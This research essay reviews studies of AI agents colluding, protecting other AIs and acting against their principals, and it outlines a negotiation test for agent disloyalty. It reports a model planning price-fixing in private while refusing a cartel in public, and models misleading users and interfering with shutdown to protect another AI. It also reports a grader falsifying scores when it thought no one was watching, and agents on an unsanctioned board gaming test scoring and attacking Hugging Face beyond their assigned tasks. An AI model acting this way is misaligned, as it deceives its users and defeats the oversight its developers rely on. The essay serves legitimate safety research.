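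NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Anyone who read only the agents' messages to each other would have thought it had behaved well.

### Accepting a secret ally

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept an offer to join a secret alliance. Four agents played a competitive game, and one of them was offered either a private channel or private hints to share with a partner of its choice. The agent was told that this was unfair to the other players, and it was free to refuse. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time.

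The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the researchers described the same private channel in neutral words, Qwen accepted it 58 percent of the time and Claude accepted it every time. Their refusals depended on how the channel was described, and a rival seeking a secret deal is unlikely to describe it as unfair.

Each alliance also needed the partner's consent, so a single refusal could block it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of its alliances took effect. A friendly AI might also block a two-party deal by refusing, but in a larger group the others could go ahead without it.

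The agents in these games were not acting on anyone's behalf. They were instructed to survive and score points. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, while eight other models with published weights accepted them as often as before.

### Favouring another AI

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives the most direct evidence that an AI may put another AI before its user. Eight models from American and Chinese developers worked on tasks in which another AI faced being shut down. Nobody told them to protect it, and they learned only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes protected it against the user's instructions, for example by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown. They did so even when they recognised the other AI as uncooperative, but more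 often when it was cooperative, and the highest rate was 99 percent.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (2026) reports that in some cases a model assigned to grade another AI gave accurate scores when it thought people were watching and falsified them when it thought they were not. This was disloyal to the user, who wanted honest grades.

The reason is less clear. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) mentions two possibilities. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from the text they learned from, or their training against causing harm may extend to deleting an AI. A model with either motive might protect another AI from deletion and still bargain hard against it for a human. The AI being protected was also not a rival making demands on the user, and letting such a rival take something people needed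 would be a much bigger step.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a much smaller bias in a simpler test. They showed 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as humans. The difference between the human label and no label could easily be chance.

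Loyalty among AIs may have little to do with this. When the researchers arbitrarily divided participants into blue and green groups, the models followed their own group 16.4 percent of the time and the other group 4.2 percent. Models that reasoned before answering lost most of these biases, which is reassuring because many current models do so.

AI agents may also favour similar models when bargaining. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, most models closed more deals with models from the same series than with others. They may bargain less hard with those models, or similar training may lead them to make offers the other is more likely to accept. The number of deals does not show whether any principal got a worse price.

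### The message board

In a real incident in July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

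Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that would give the group information. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond what they had been asked to do.

The incident weakens the argument that AIs must solve the problem of trust before they can work together against people's wishes, since these agents were working together in this way within days. But they had little to bargain over, because they all came from one developer and had the same goal, a passing score. If their principal was OpenAI, they failed it by pursuing the goal it had set them through methods it did not want. METR found no rival that had induced them to do this.

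METR's account has some gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not capture all of the communication.

### How to test for a sale

None of these experiments offers an agent a reward for giving up its principal's interests to another developer's agent. In a direct test, Ann and Ben could each have an agent from a different developer, and the two agents would have to divide something of real value. An ordinary deal would give each person $50, but Ben's agent could also propose a side deal that benefits Ann's agent.

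| Deal | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total | Ann's agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deal | $50 | $50 | $100 | Nothing |
| Side deal | $30 | $80 | $110 | A benefit of its own |

The side deal creates a joint gain of $10, but Ann loses $20. If her agent accepts it, the agent may have sold her out or may just be a poor negotiator. To tell these apart, researchers would also run the test without any benefit for the agent. Suppose it accepts the worse terms 12 percent of the time without the benefit and 30 percent with it. The difference of 18 percentage points would measure its willingness to sell her out. About 80 negotiations of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a rise from 12 to 15 percent would take about 2,000 of each. Even rare disloyalty matters if a single settlement could be permanent.

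Other comparisons would show whether Ann's agent favours other AIs. Ben could negotiate in person in some runs, and in others he could use an agent from the same developer as Ann's. If Ann's agent betrayed her equally often to humans and to AIs, it would be corruptible but not biased towards other AIs.

Ann should also take part in the test. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a design in which a simulated user can give guidance at the start and answer the agent's questions during the negotiation, and must consent to the final deal. If a real person played Ann in that role, researchers could see whether her agent told her about its own benefit, as Safer-4 told the White House about its bargain in *AI 2027*, or hid it, as DeepCent-2 did. In some runs, the agent should have reason to think nobody is watching. The offer should be worded neutrally, because in Zeng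 and Rudzicz's games, calling an offer unfair was enough to make two models refuse it.

The hardest part would be finding a benefit that the agent wants. Money probably means little to today's models. Based on the message-board incident, researchers could offer information about how the agent will be graded. Based on the peer-preservation study, they could offer to keep another AI running. If Ann's agent refused, it might be loyal or might not care about the offer. Researchers would first need to show that the agent would give up something else, such as points in a game, to get the same benefit.
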